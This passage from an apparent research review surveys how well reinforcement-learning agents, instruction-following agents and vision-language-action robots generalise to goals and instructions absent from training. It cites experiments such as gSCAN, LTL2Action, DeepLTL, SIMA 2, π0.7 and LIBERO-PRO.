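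Misread rewards don't explain every failure. In a task where a robot arm has to move two cubes, better codes raised average success only from 2% to 7%. Tu and colleagues also trained a conventional goal-conditioned agent, which doesn't have to infer the goal from rewards. When both used Hilbert representations, the conventional agent averaged 37.7% success on the nine tasks and the behavioural foundation model with adjusted codes averaged 39.1%. The conventional agent therefore failed on most attempts even though it knew the goal.

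Inferring a goal from labelled states requires someone to label them first. Bagot, Lefort and Matignon (2026), in *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models*, point out that labelling may be impossible when rewards come from a person's reactions or from electricity prices. Their agent instead tries different codes as it acts, choosing ones likely to earn reward or reveal more about it. They have tested the idea only on a nine-by-nine grid.

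### Narrow features and narrow data

Adjusting the code won't help if the features can't express the reward at all. Jajoo, Sikchi and colleagues (2026), in *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline for Behavioral Foundation Models*, studied how features become too narrow. They trained a network to predict the features of the next state from the current features and the action. Prediction is easiest if all states have nearly the same features, and the features of different states grew more alike during training. As they did, the agent could represent a smaller range of rewards.

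In the maze experiments of Touati and colleagues, methods scored far lower on one dataset when their features varied along only some of their dimensions. Five methods scored below 10, and in each of them no more than 38% of the feature dimensions varied appreciably. The five methods whose features used every dimension all scored above 500. Jajoo and colleagues counteract this narrowing with a penalty that pushes the features apart, and report that their simple method then matches or beats more complicated ones.

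Narrow datasets cause a different problem. Many methods learn features by predicting where a range of policies would lead, and some of those policies choose actions that rarely appear in the data. The network's predictions for those actions are little better than guesses, but training builds further predictions on them. Jajoo and colleagues' method learns its features only from action sequences in the data, and they report that it still works on narrow datasets where earlier methods do poorly.

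### When the surroundings change too

Most of these tests change the reward but not the environment. Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, changed both. Their simplest test uses a nine-by-nine grid whose cells can be rearranged, so that any two cells may be neighbours. Behavioural foundation models handled new rewards as long as the arrangement stayed the same, but their performance collapsed when the training data came from several arrangements. An agent that can't tell which arrangement it is in learns a compromise between them, which may not work well in any of them.

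The researchers therefore added a component that infers the current environment from the agent's recent experience. They tested it on a simulated humanoid that had to copy recorded human movements. Under familiar conditions, a model trained without changes in wind or gravity had an average joint-position error of 117. Training across varied conditions raised the error to 133, and adding the new component brought it down to 122. Under conditions more extreme than those in training, the error was 195 for the model trained without changes, 152 with varied training, and 146 with varied training and the new component. Variety in training therefore helped most where conditions were least familiar.

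Grigsby and colleagues then combined this component with ordinary reward training in an agent called MetaBFM. They trained it on 10,000 variants of the walker, rewarding only walking forwards, and tested it on walking backwards, crouching and walking in a crouch. An agent trained only on the supplied reward failed to follow the new ones. MetaBFM improved on all three when it inferred the goal from the rewards it received, but this took many episodes. In another test, the agent had to find a target in wind, and no training target lay in the upper-left quarter of the map. MetaBFM did much better than the reward-trained agent on targets in that quarter, although it needed more than 20 episodes to perform at its best. It also practised many goals of its own during training, and some of these may have been in the missing quarter, so it may already have been rewarded for reaching targets there.

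MetaBFM had less success with robot arms. It performed well on 45 training tasks but failed on five new manipulation tasks, whether or not it tried to infer the goal from rewards. But in the same 50 environments, it could learn to reach new target positions that it had passed through while exploring. It could apply behaviour it already had to a new goal but couldn't produce an unfamiliar kind of manipulation.

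### Half a circle of training goals

Experimenters can leave a region of target states out of the training data and test whether the agent can reach it. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *What is Essential for Unseen Goal Generalization of Offline Goal-conditioned RL?*, did this with a point moving on a plane. Most of the training paths and targets lay on the upper half of a circle of radius 10, while the test targets lay all the way around that circle and around a larger one of radius 20. The best policy everywhere is to head for the target at the highest speed allowed, so an agent that learned this from the upper half could reach any target on either circle.

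Some algorithms learned it and others did not, even from the same data:

- **Plain imitation** copies the actions in the data. It generalised well from clean expert paths, but with noisy paths it learned the noise.
- **Unrestrained value learning** picks whichever action it estimates to be best. It overestimated actions that weren't in the data and produced odd, wandering paths.
- **Pessimistic value learning** lowers its estimates for unfamiliar actions to prevent such mistakes. With clean expert data, its paths stayed in the upper half of the plane even when the target was in the lower half.
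- **Weighted imitation** copies the data but gives more weight to actions that turned out better than average. It did well with every dataset.

Pessimism failed because the point has to move in directions that are rare in the data to reach the lower half, and the algorithm treats rare directions as bad. This is sensible when unfamiliar actions might be dangerous, but here it prevented the agent from applying a rule that works everywhere. The pessimistic agent generalised reasonably well only when the dataset was large and varied enough.

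Yang and colleagues also prove a bound on the loss of an imitating agent on new goals:

loss ≤ 2R/(1 − γ)² × (imitation error + expert gap + d + sampling error)

Here R is the largest possible reward, and the expert gap is the difference between the policy the agent imitates and the best one. The distribution shift, d, measures how much the test goals differ from the training goals. It is twice the largest difference between the training and testing probabilities of any set of starts and goals.

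If the training targets are spread evenly over the upper half of the circle and the test targets over the whole of it, the lower half has a probability of 0 in training and 0.5 in testing, so d = 1. For the circle of radius 20, which doesn't overlap with the training targets, d = 2, the largest possible value. But d would also be 2 for a circle of radius 10.01, because it depends only on how much the distributions overlap, not on how far apart they are. The bound is also very loose. With γ = 0.9 and R = 1, a shift of 1 allows a loss of 200, although no agent could lose more than 10. It is therefore unsurprising that weighted imitation generalised far better than the bound guarantees.

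The theorem is more useful as a guide to training. If we don't know the test goals, the safest choice is to weight all starts and goals equally, because this minimises d in the worst case. Yang and colleagues used this idea in GOAT, a weighted imitation algorithm. It gives extra weight to starts and goals for which several value estimates differ, since these tend to be the rare ones.

### The other side of the table

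The same researchers built a harder test with a simulated robot arm and hand, with nine tasks whose goals lie in the trained region and 17 whose goals lie outside it. In one group, the arm learned to push a box around the right side of a table and then had to push it to the left side. For most groups, the researchers removed every path that led outside the trained region, so relabelling couldn't have rewarded the new goals by accident. These goals meet the strict definition of unrewarded better than most in the literature. For the robot hand, the researchers varied the scale of the goals but didn't filter the data.

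| Method | Success in trained region | Success on 17 other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GOAT, best version | 91% | 71% |
| WGCSL, an earlier weighted imitation method | 88% | 62% |
| GoFAR, another weighted imitation method | 83% | 41% |
| Pessimistic value learning | 69% | 47% |
| Plain imitation | 60% | 22% |
| Unrestrained value learning | 45% | 24% |

The gap between the two columns is about 20 points for both GOAT and unrestrained value learning, but GOAT succeeds three times as often on the new tasks.

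Four of the 17 tasks start the object in a new place but have goals in the trained region. GOAT averages 68% without them, so they have little effect on the overall result. A bigger problem is that the researchers don't give a specialist's score for each new task, so when GOAT succeeds less often on a new goal, part of the reason may be that the goal is harder for any agent.

### Farther goals and joined routes

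In several of these tasks, the agent must go farther than it ever did in training, and its success depends heavily on the task. GOAT's success rate fell from 100% for near targets to 91% for far ones when the arm only had to move its gripper to a point, from 97% to 78% when it had to push a box from a nearby starting point, and from 77% to 25% when it had to slide an object. A likely reason is that the arm can reach or push farther by repeating what it already does, whereas sliding an object farther requires a harder push than any in the data.

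Long journeys pose a different problem when the data contain only pieces of them. Suppose one stored path leads from A to B and another from B to C, but none leads from A to C. If relabelling takes substitute goals only from the same path, no training example starts at A with C as the goal. An agent that learns by imitation must then rely on its network to generalise from the separate paths.

Value learning can join the two paths, provided that training also uses C as a goal for the first path. If each path takes two steps and γ = 0.9, the value of B for the goal C is 0.9. Working backwards from B then gives A a value of 0.9² × 0.9 = 0.729, which is correct for a four-step journey. C was already rewarded as a goal because the second path reached it, so only the combination of start and goal is new.

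OGBench tests this ability with mazes in which a four-legged robot learns from short journeys and then has to make longer ones. The success rates that Tu and colleagues report, using their adjusted codes, show a large difference between two kinds of learned goal representation:

| Maze and training data | Hilbert | Forward-backward |
|---|---|---|
| Medium maze, long journeys | 88% | 89% |
| Medium maze, short journeys | 31% | 80% |
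| Large maze, long journeys | 64% | 64% |
| Large maze, short journeys | 14% | 46% |

The two representations are almost equally good when the data contains long journeys, but with data from undirected exploration, success in the medium maze was 7% with the Hilbert representation and 49% with the forward-backward one. A test on the long journeys alone would not have shown this difference. The Hilbert representation did better in the task with two cubes, where it reached 26% and the forward-backward one 3%.

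### What predicts a small gap

Agents do much better when their training data has good coverage. In Touati and colleagues' maze, the same forward-backward method scored 326, 410 or 710 depending only on which exploration algorithm collected the data. The data must include behaviour that the agent can reuse to reach the new goal, but the robot-arm results show that it doesn't have to include the goal itself.

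The choice of algorithm can matter as much. Yang and colleagues added the components of GOAT to plain imitation one at a time and measured success on the 17 new tasks. Relabelling raised the success rate from 22% to 29%, and giving more weight to better actions raised it to 53%. Extra weight for rare starts and goals, motivated by the distribution-shift term, added only 4.5 points. Most of the improvement on new goals came from identifying good actions in the data, which also helps with trained goals.

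The goal representation has to make the right distinctions, and making it larger doesn't necessarily help. With the usual way of inferring the code, an agent in a maze performed much worse with ten times as many features.

An agent that does better than another on trained goals can do worse on new ones. GoFAR beat pessimistic value learning by about 15 points on the robot tasks in the trained region, but lost to it by 6 points on those outside it.

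## How well do agents carry out new combinations of familiar instructions?

To test an agent on a new combination of familiar instructions, experimenters can train it to pick up pigs and to visit sheep, then ask it to "pick up the sheep" for the first time. The agent may have learned a shortcut that works only for the instructions it practised, like the rule that failed on (3,3) in the seven-by-seven room. Simple simulated worlds are good for finding such shortcuts because experimenters control every instruction the agent practises.

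### Picking up a sheep for the first time

*Zero-Shot Task Generalization with Multi-Task Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Oh et al., 2017) tested an agent on new combinations of familiar verbs and objects in Minecraft. The agent had to visit, pick up or turn into ice seven kinds of object, and it trained on only some of the verb-object pairs. After training, it succeeded in 99.8% of episodes with those pairs but in only 34.8% with new ones.

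The researchers then added a second training objective, based on analogies. The network turns each instruction into a list of numbers, its code, and the new objective pushes the difference between "pick up" and "visit" to be the same for every object:

code(pick up sheep) − code(visit sheep) = code(pick up pig) − code(visit pig)

Suppose each code has two numbers, and training has put "visit pig" at (1, 0), "visit sheep" at (1, 2) and "pick up pig" at (4, 0). The analogy then puts "pick up sheep" at (4, 2). Two other terms in the objective keep the codes of different instructions apart, because the network could otherwise satisfy every analogy by giving all instructions the same code. With this objective, success on new pairs rose from 34.8% to 99.5%. The objective acts only on the codes, so most of the earlier failures probably came from misreading the instruction rather than lacking skill.

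The analogies also gave the network information that it couldn't have worked out for itself. In another experiment, "interact with" meant picking up some kinds of object and transforming others, and the agent was tested on kinds it had never practised on. It succeeded in 2.2% of episodes without analogies and 99.7% with them. The instruction doesn't indicate which action a new object needs, but the analogies did, because the researchers drew them only between objects that need the same action. Training therefore provided this information even though the agent had never earned a reward for these goals.

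### More objects and a better view

*Environmental drivers of systematicity and generalisation in a situated agent* (Hill, Lampinen and colleagues, 2019) reports good results from an agent that was given no information about how instructions relate to one another. The agent saw a simulated room from a first-person perspective. It learned to find every object but to lift only some of them, and then lifted the others almost every time when told to. After learning to lift every object but to put only some of them on a bed or a tray, it put the others in the right place more than 90% of the time.

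These results depended on how many objects the agent practised with. In a version with ten objects, it practised putting only three of them on the bed, and its success with the other seven was 63%. The agent's view also mattered. When the researchers rebuilt this task as a flat grid, which the agent saw from above, success with the seven objects was 40%. It rose to 60% when they gave the agent a smaller view that moved with it, although success on the practised instructions fell from 99% to 93%. The moving view probably helped with new instructions because an object one step to the agent's left always appears in the same part of the view, so whatever the agent learns about approaching one object applies to the rest.

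Acting in the world also helped. Hill and colleagues trained a classifier to choose which of two objects in a single image matched a description such as "red ball". It was right 80% of the time on new combinations of colour and shape. An agent with almost the same network could walk around and see the objects from many angles, and it was right every time.

### Finding something that is not a box

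Hill and colleagues' work on negation comes close to testing a goal opposed to a trained one, such as keeping away from (5,1), though none of these experiments does so directly. They put two objects in the room and told the agent either to find a box or to find something that was not a box. In the second case, one object was a box, and the agent earned its reward by going to the other. The agent practised "find" with every object word but "not" with only some of them.

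| Words practised with "not" | Success with those words | Success with "not" and other words |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 40% |
| 40 | 97% | 60% |
| 100 | 91% | 78% |

The agent that practised with six words scored below the 50% expected from guessing between two objects. Told to find something that was not a toothbrush, it was more likely to go to the toothbrush. This is understandable, because every reward it had earned for an instruction containing "toothbrush" had come from going to one. Hill and colleagues suspect that it had learned "not a box" as a name for the other objects in its small practice set, which doesn't help with a word it had never practised with "not". With a hundred words the agent did much better, but its normalised score was still only 0.56, where 1 is perfect.

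The agent on the ring with the coin and the key could handle a minus sign by comparing predictions. Hill and colleagues' agent instead uses a network that maps the instruction and the image directly to an action, without comparing predictions, so it has to learn from examples how "not" changes the meaning of a word.

### Walking to the small red circle, cautiously

*A Benchmark for Systematic Generalization in Grounded Language Understanding* (Ruis, Andreas and colleagues, 2020) introduces gSCAN, the most systematic test of this kind, which is designed to separate different kinds of novelty. An agent on a small grid gets a command such as "walk to the small red circle cautiously" and must produce the whole sequence of actions without mistakes. It learns from more than 300,000 demonstrations rather than from rewards, so a goal counts as unrewarded here if no demonstration showed it.

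Ruis and colleagues tested a recurrent network, which reads and writes sequences one item at a time. A year later, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic Generalization on gSCAN*, tried a Transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models. In their version, information flows in both directions between the words and the grid.

| What is new in the test | Ruis and colleagues, recurrent network | Qiu and colleagues, Transformer |
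|---|---|---|
| Only the layout of the grid | 98% | 100% |
| Calling a yellow square "yellow" | 55% | 100% |
| Having a red square as the target | 24% | 99% |
| Calling a circle "small" when it was never the smallest before | 35% | 99% |
| Pushing a heavy square that the agent has only pulled | 93% | 100% |
| Walking to a target in the south-west | 0% | 0% |
| "Cautiously", after one example | 0% | 0% |
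| Pulling "while spinning" | 23% | 22% |
| Action sequences longer than any in training | 2% | not tested |

Some of the scores in the middle column, though low, still overstate the recurrent network's ability. When a command gave the circle's colour as well as its size, the network chose correctly about half the time, but the grid always held two circles of that colour, so it was probably guessing between them.

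The Transformer solved nearly every test in which the agent had to pick out the right object. This was mostly due to the two-way flow of information. Without it, the scores for yellow squares, red squares and small circles were 31%, 32% and 43%. The network needed many demonstrations for such a simple world, and its performance on most tests fell sharply when it was trained on less than about 40% of them.

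The remaining failures are harder to explain, because the agent usually identified the correct destination. In the south-west test, Ruis and colleagues' network paid attention to the correct square and ended in the right row or column 63% of the time. It typically walked all the way west and then failed to turn south. It had walked west and south many times, but no demonstration had required that pattern of turns.

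In the adverb tests, the Transformer reached the right final position 98% of the time for "cautiously" and 88% for "while spinning." In most failures, it therefore acted on the right object but in the wrong manner, competently pursuing a slightly different goal that left out the adverb. More examples of "cautiously" barely helped the recurrent network, which reached only 5% accuracy after fifty.

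Two later papers proposed specialised designs for these failures. *Recursive Decoding* (2022) addresses the new direction and the longer sequences, and *Improving Systematic Generalization Through Modularity and Augmentation* (2022) addresses the adverbs. But a design that fixes one kind of failure may make another worse. Qiu and colleagues created new commands that describe an object by its position relative to another, such as "a blue square north of a red circle". When the test used the new relation "south west of", their Transformer scored 50%, while a version without the two-way flow scored 87%. The version with the two-way flow had been slightly better on comparable familiar relations.

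Researchers are still finding combinations that small Transformers can't handle. *What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?* (2026) introduces TranSGrid, a set of 4,800 grid problems, and tests seven Transformers with 1 million to 88 million parameters. All seven did substantially worse on these problems than on an ordinary held-out test. Either of two simplifications common in earlier tests almost eliminated the gap, so high scores on those tests may overstate what the networks can do.

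Whether an experiment tests new combinations depends on how the researchers divide the instructions. If they sample training and test instructions at random from the same source, some test combinations may have appeared in training. *Inductive Biases for Zero-shot Systematic Generalization in Language-informed Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore adds a split to BabyAI, a widely used set of grid tasks, by keeping instructions that contain particular words out of training.

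### Why longer instructions are sometimes easy

The recurrent network scored 2% on longer action sequences because its accuracy fell sharply just past 15 actions, the length of the longest sequences it was trained on. It got 95% of new sequences within that limit right, but 19% of those with 16 actions, 2% of those with 17, and less than 1% of anything longer. Small errors adding up don't explain this drop, because if each extra action had added the same small risk of error, the network would have got nearly 95% of the 16-action sequences right.

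Oh and colleagues' agent coped far better with longer lists of instructions. It trained on lists of four. It completed 95% of those without a mistake, and 75% of lists of 20. If every instruction carries the same independent risk of failure, 95% on lists of four implies 0.95⁵, or 77%, on lists of 20. The drop in success therefore came almost entirely from the extra opportunities to fail. When the instructions in the longer lists were also new, success fell to 56%, which corresponds to roughly twice as many errors per instruction.

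The difference probably comes from how the agent kept its place in the list. One part held a pointer to the current instruction and either kept it there or moved it by one place, while another part carried out the instruction it pointed to. Carrying out the fifteenth instruction was therefore much like carrying out the third. The agent could also interrupt an instruction to collect a bonus from a box that had just appeared, then return to its place.

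### Reach A, then B, and avoid C on the way

Some researchers write instructions in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. It has symbols for "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "until" (U). The instruction "reach A, then B, and avoid C on the way" becomes

¬C U (A ∧ (¬C U B))

An instruction such as "avoid C until you reach A, then avoid C until you reach B" can be written as a logical formula. A program can generate millions of these formulas and check whether the agent has satisfied them. *LTL2Action* (Vaezipoor, Li and colleagues, 2021) trained an agent on them in a seven-by-seven grid with 12 letters, each of which appears on two tiles.

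Their method rewrites the formula after every step so that it describes only what the agent still has to do. The rule for "until" is

remainder of (X U Y) = remainder of Y ∨ (remainder of X ∧ (X U Y))

On an empty tile, the agent has not reached A, so the part after the first "until" cannot be satisfied yet. The agent has also avoided C, so the instruction stays the same. When it reaches A, only ¬C U B remains of the part after the first "until", and the rule gives "(¬C U B) or the original instruction". This simplifies to ¬C U B because any route that satisfies the original instruction also satisfies ¬C U B.

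| The agent steps on | What remains | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| An empty tile | ¬C U (A ∧ (¬C U B)) | 0 |
| A | ¬C U B | 0 |
| An empty tile | ¬C U B | 0 |
| B | true | 1 |

If the agent steps on C before it reaches B, the formula becomes false and the agent gets a reward of −1. If the formula instead contained a literal "never C", the requirement to avoid C would remain after the agent reached B, and no finite number of steps can establish that the agent will always avoid it. The agent could then be penalized for touching C but never rewarded for success.

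Vaezipoor and colleagues tested agents on formulas larger than any in training. In the table, a score of 1 means the agent completed every instruction, −1 means it broke a prohibition every time, and running out of time counts as 0.

| Method | Trained sizes | Sequences of 6 targets (trained on up to 3) | 3 sequences at once (trained on up to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting, with a network that follows the formula's structure | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.57 |
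| Rewriting, with a network that reads the formula symbol by symbol | 0.89 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| No rewriting | 0.32 | −0.03 | −0.35 |

Rewriting makes long sequences easier because it turns a new goal into a familiar one. After the agent reaches the first three of six targets, the remaining formula is within the length it trained on. Rewriting doesn't make three simultaneous sequences familiar, because three prohibitions apply from the start and training never had more than two. In tasks without prohibitions, the best networks did almost as well on 12 simultaneous sequences as on up to four.

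An agent also has to look beyond the next target. Vaezipoor and colleagues describe two rooms with doors that lock behind the agent. Both rooms have a blue tile, but one also has a red tile and the other a green tile. An agent told to reach blue and then green will choose the wrong room half the time if it considers only the first target.

*DeepLTL* (Jackermeier and Abate, 2024) leaves more of the work to ordinary software. A program converts the formula into an automaton, a diagram of the stages in completing it, and lists the possible routes through that diagram. Each route is a sequence of things to reach and avoid. For our formula, the sequence is "reach A while avoiding C, then reach B while avoiding C". The network trains on random sequences of this kind. Given a new formula, it estimates the agent's chances of completing each route, and the agent follows the route with the best chances.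 If an instruction allows either of two targets, the agent can therefore choose the safer one.

On 16 complicated formulas in three environments, DeepLTL had an average success rate of 96%, compared with 61% for LTL2Action. DeepLTL's lowest success rate on any formula was 86%, and LTL2Action's was 7%. DeepLTL can also follow instructions with no end point, such as alternating between two places forever.

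These formulas did not appear in training, but the goals they express may have. DeepLTL practised sequences of this kind, so training could easily have rewarded it for reaching A and then B while avoiding C. Much of its success on new formulas comes from an algorithm that translates them into familiar tasks, so that success is weaker evidence that the network itself can pursue an unrewarded goal.

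More recent work uses the same approach with harder formulas. *One Subgoal at a Time* (2025) adds test formulas with longer sequences and more things to avoid. *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (2026) criticises DeepLTL for giving the network unstructured lists of acceptable situations, and replaces the lists with short logical formulas that show how the situations relate.

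### Games in generated worlds

DeepMind tried much greater variety in XLand, a collection of three-dimensional worlds and multiplayer games that a program generates. It trained successive generations of agents, each learning from the best agent of the previous one. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) reports that the final agents had broad ability on held-out tasks and failed catastrophically on only a small percentage, tasks it describes as impossible for humans. However, an agent can avoid catastrophic failure and still play badly. For complex tasks outside the training distribution, the paper emphasises how quickly the agents improved with further training, which doesn't show how competent they were before it.

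### What each kind of novelty costs

Agents' success rates drop only slightly on new combinations that just require choosing a new target for a familiar action. With varied practice or a suitable network, the success rate on new pairs of verb and object, or colour and shape, is often within a few points of the rate on practised pairs. Success rates drop much further when the new combination requires an unfamiliar pattern of movement, such as walking south-west or pulling while spinning.

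Longer instructions reduce an agent's performance only slightly if it can reliably track what remains to be done; otherwise, performance drops sharply. The effect of negation depends mainly on how much the agent has practised it. Hill and colleagues' agent lost 60 points on new words after practising "not" with six words, but only 13 after practising with a hundred. LTL2Action had practised avoiding letters in a huge variety of formulas, and its performance didn't drop on longer ones until it faced more prohibitions at once than it had seen before.

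Results vary most when instructions contain new elements. Vaezipoor and colleagues normally give each letter its own on/off input to the network, and training can't teach the network anything about an input that is always off. In a separate experiment, they gave each letter a random code of three numbers and used the same code in the formula and on the grid. The agent then scored 0.67 when half the letters were new and 0.61 when all of them were, while random behaviour scored −0.37. It didn't need to know anything about the new letters, because it only had to find the tile whose code matched the one in the formula. An agent that encounters the word "cautiously" for the first time can't use this kind of matching, since neither the word nor the grid indicates which movements are required.

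## Do robots and game-playing agents follow instructions absent from their training?

A network trained on text and pictures from the web may learn the meaning of "cautiously" before it is trained on any cautious movements. Many engineers now build robots and game-playing agents on such networks, hoping these systems will correctly interpret requests that nobody has demonstrated.

### From captions to motor commands

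A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text, so it can describe a photograph or answer a question about it. Engineers turn it into a vision-language-action model by training it further on recordings of robots at work, usually with a person operating the robot. Each recording comes with an instruction, and training adjusts the network to maximise

average of log π(actions | camera images, joint positions, instruction)

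The network therefore learns to imitate the recorded actions, so any goal achieved in a recording is a trained goal.

*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a model from the robotics company Physical Intelligence. About 4 billion of its 5 billion parameters come from Gemma 3, a vision-language model. Another 860 million form an "action expert", which starts from random numbers and refines them in five steps into the next 50 motor commands. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 before it switches to a newer set. Google DeepMind has taken the same approach in its Gemini Robotics models and, for video games, in SIMA 2.

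*SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) gives an example of what the original model can contribute. A user told the agent to "Go to the house colored like a ripe tomato." In its written reasoning, the agent identified this as the red house down the street, and it then walked there. The agent had learned from gameplay how to walk to a house, and the original model's knowledge of tomatoes allowed it to turn a strange instruction into a familiar goal.

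Models learn much less about movement from web data. Without game training, the small Gemini model that SIMA 2 was built from completed only 3.2% of tasks across SIMA 2's ten training worlds, and a larger Gemini model completed 7.0%. Training a model on actions can also weaken abilities it already had. The SIMA Team mixed ordinary Gemini training data with the gameplay to limit this, but the finished agent still scored 15% lower than the original model on a mathematics test and about 20% lower on a science test.

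### New kitchens, reversed chores and an air fryer

Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 on several kinds of novelty. To test new scenes, they took the robot to four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data and gave it 14 sequences of three to six instructions for ordinary chores, such as tidying up and wiping up spills. π0.7 followed far more of the instructions than two earlier models from the same company. To test new wording, they asked for "the object I would use to eat soup" instead of a spoon. The earlier models followed plain instructions well but indirect ones like this much less well, and π0.7 did better than they did on the indirect ones.

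Two tests reversed familiar tasks. In the training data, rubbish always went in the bin and dishes in a tub when a table was cleared, and food always went from the fridge to the microwave. The researchers asked the models to put dishes in the bin and rubbish in the tub, and to move food from the microwave to the fridge. The earlier models struggled with both reversals, and π0.7 did much better.

For the microwave task, π0.7 needed a second network that generates an image of how the scene should look after the next step. The image changes only the description of the goal, so the robot must already have been capable of the movements.

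Another test used a familiar goal but a new robot. Most of the laundry recordings came from small, light arms, and none came from the longer, heavier pair that had to fold a shirt. π0.7 succeeded in 80% of attempts, and ten expert human operators, who had also never folded a shirt with those arms, succeeded in 81%. The model gripped the cloth from directly above, which suits the larger arms, rather than simply copying the tilted grip that people often used when operating the smaller robot.

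The tasks closest to unrewarded goals were short ones for which the company had collected no robot data, such as pressing the plunger of a French press, spinning a desk fan and wiping a pair of headphones. π0.7 could do these when simply asked. It couldn't cook a sweet potato in an air fryer on request, because the task has several stages and can take five minutes, but it could when a person talked it through the stages with instructions such as "open the air fryer". The researchers then trained a separate model to give these instructions, using only records of the coaching, and the robot did about as well without a person. By then the overall task was no longer new, although nobody had demonstrated the movements for it.

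Ai and colleagues put success at above 90% for many familiar tasks and at 60–80% for unfamiliar tasks or unfamiliar pairings of task and robot. They say they can't be sure which tasks were unfamiliar because the dataset is so large and varied. For example, similar kitchen appliances appear in its videos of people and in recordings from other laboratories. The variety of the training data affected performance on new short tasks, which fell substantially when the researchers removed the fifth of the robot data with the most varied tasks, but much less when they removed a random fifth.

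### Games that SIMA 2 had never played

SIMA 2 takes the screen image as input and controls a keyboard and mouse, as a human player does. The SIMA Team trained it on recordings of people playing, then with reinforcement learning on tasks whose completion a program could check. They kept Minecraft and ASKA, a Viking survival game, out of both stages.

Many of the goals in these games were familiar, although the scenery, menus and rules were new. ASKA involves gathering resources, crafting and building, which SIMA 2 had practised elsewhere. When asked to find a campfire there, it looked around, recognised one in the distance and walked to it. Its predecessor, SIMA 1, had also trained on campfires but struggled to find one in the new game. Much of SIMA 2's improvement over SIMA 1 may therefore come from recognising familiar goals in new surroundings.

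In Minecraft, SIMA 2 completed tasks in 26 of 50 categories, compared with two for SIMA 1. A category counted even if the agent failed in some of its 15 starting configurations, so the agent's success rate could be well below 52%. Gemini had also learned about Minecraft from the web, so the game was absent only from the agent's gameplay training.

The SIMA Team compared these results with those of people playing the games for the first time, who succeeded on about 19% of a sample of Minecraft tasks and 32% of a sample of ASKA tasks. The team suggests that the agent is approaching the level of a human newcomer. The human success rates are low partly because the time limits were strict. Only people's first attempts were a fair comparison, because they learned so fast. People tended to run out of time, whereas the agent tended to explore badly.

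### Robots that ignore the instruction

Much of the evidence against vision-language-action models comes from LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. LIBERO tests a model on the same tasks it trained on, with only tiny changes in where the objects start, and many models score above 90%. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) changed the tasks more substantially, and scores fell as low as 0%.

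One of the original tasks was to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When the researchers replaced the dressing with a can of alphabet soup, the arm picked up the soup. When they removed the dressing altogether, it grasped at the air where the bottle used to be. The arm made nearly the same movements when the instruction was "xxx".

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed in *LIBERO-Plus* that a robot model can seem to understand instructions while making little use of them. When they rewrote the instructions in more complicated language, the success rate of one model, OpenVLA-OFT, fell only from 97% to 82%. When they gave it no instruction at all, its success rate hardly changed on one group of tasks, though it fell considerably on longer tasks. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and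 the models they tested tended to carry on with the original task.

A network can learn to ignore instructions when the training objective doesn't penalize it for doing so. If a scene appears in training only with the instruction "pick up the soup", the camera image is enough to predict the recorded actions, so a network that ignores the words can fit the data as well as one that uses them. If half the recordings of that scene instead showed the robot picking up tomato sauce, a network that ignored the words could give each movement a probability of only one half, while one that used them could give the correct movement a probability near 1. Ai and colleagues describe the same problem in their own field and set out to test for it with the reversed chores.

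*ΔWAM* (2026) reports a 91.2% success rate on the reworded instructions in LIBERO-Plus, higher than the rates it lists for competing models. But the goals in that test stay the same, so a model could do well without using the instructions. Changing the goal, for example by asking for the tomato sauce, is a much better test of whether a model can follow a new instruction.

Some failures in these tests have nothing to do with language, because the robot fails at exactly the goal it trained on when the setting changes slightly. The success rate of another model, π0, fell from 94% to 7% when Fei and colleagues changed only the arm's starting position. When Zhou, Xu and colleagues moved the objects by more than 0.2 units, two of the three models they tested failed completely, and the arm reached for the old location. The third, π0.5, an ancestor of π0.7, coped with shifts of up to about 0.4 units.

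Zhou, Xu and colleagues also found a failure that is harder to classify. The model could put a bowl on the stove and turn the stove on, but it consistently failed when one instruction combined the two tasks. The movements were familiar, so it probably couldn't turn the instruction into a sequence of steps, much as π0.7 couldn't plan the air fryer task on its own.

### Reaching for the right object and then dropping it

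To tell a robot that misunderstood from one that fumbled, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From Intention to Execution*, recorded how far the robot got. In 50 simulated tasks, most of which involved putting one object on another, they noted whether the gripper came close to the correct object, whether it grasped the object, and whether it finished the task. Their measurements allow us to split the success rate into two factors:

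success rate = (share of runs that reach the right object) × (share of those runs that finish the task)

The last column of this table is the second factor, calculated from their results for a version of π0 fine-tuned on a public dataset of robot recordings.

| What was new | Reached the right object | Finished the task | Finished, of those that reached it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99% | 48% | 48% |
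| The object to pick up | 94% | 49% | 53% |
| The object to put it on | 100% | 24% | 24% |
| A "don't" about an irrelevant object | 72% | 22% | 31% |
| A description that needs common sense | 90% | 26% | 29% |
| The same, with distracting objects nearby | 39% | 11% | 27% |

The robot executed even familiar tasks poorly, finishing fewer than half of the runs in which it reached the right object. A new object to pick up made almost no difference, but a new destination halved the success rate without making the robot reach for the wrong object.

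In the last row, by contrast, the instruction might ask for orange juice when there is an orange beside the carton. Compared with familiar tasks, the share of runs that reached the right object fell by 61%, and the share of those that went on to finish fell by 43%. Choosing the wrong object reduced success more than errors in execution did.

The first factor, how often the robot reaches the right object, probably overstates its understanding. A run counts as a success on this measure if the gripper comes close to the right object at any moment. The simplest scenes contain only the two objects named in the instruction, so a robot that habitually reaches for whatever it can pick up would do well. The measure also doesn't check whether the robot knows where to put the object, so some of the failures with new destinations could be due to misunderstanding the instruction. The scenes with distracting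 objects are a fairer test, and the robot does much worse in them.

More robot data didn't help in this experiment. The version of π0 in the table, which had trained on a large collection of other robot recordings before the public dataset, succeeded in 30% of runs overall. A version that skipped those recordings and trained the vision-language model directly on the public dataset succeeded in 49%.

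### Words the robot had never written

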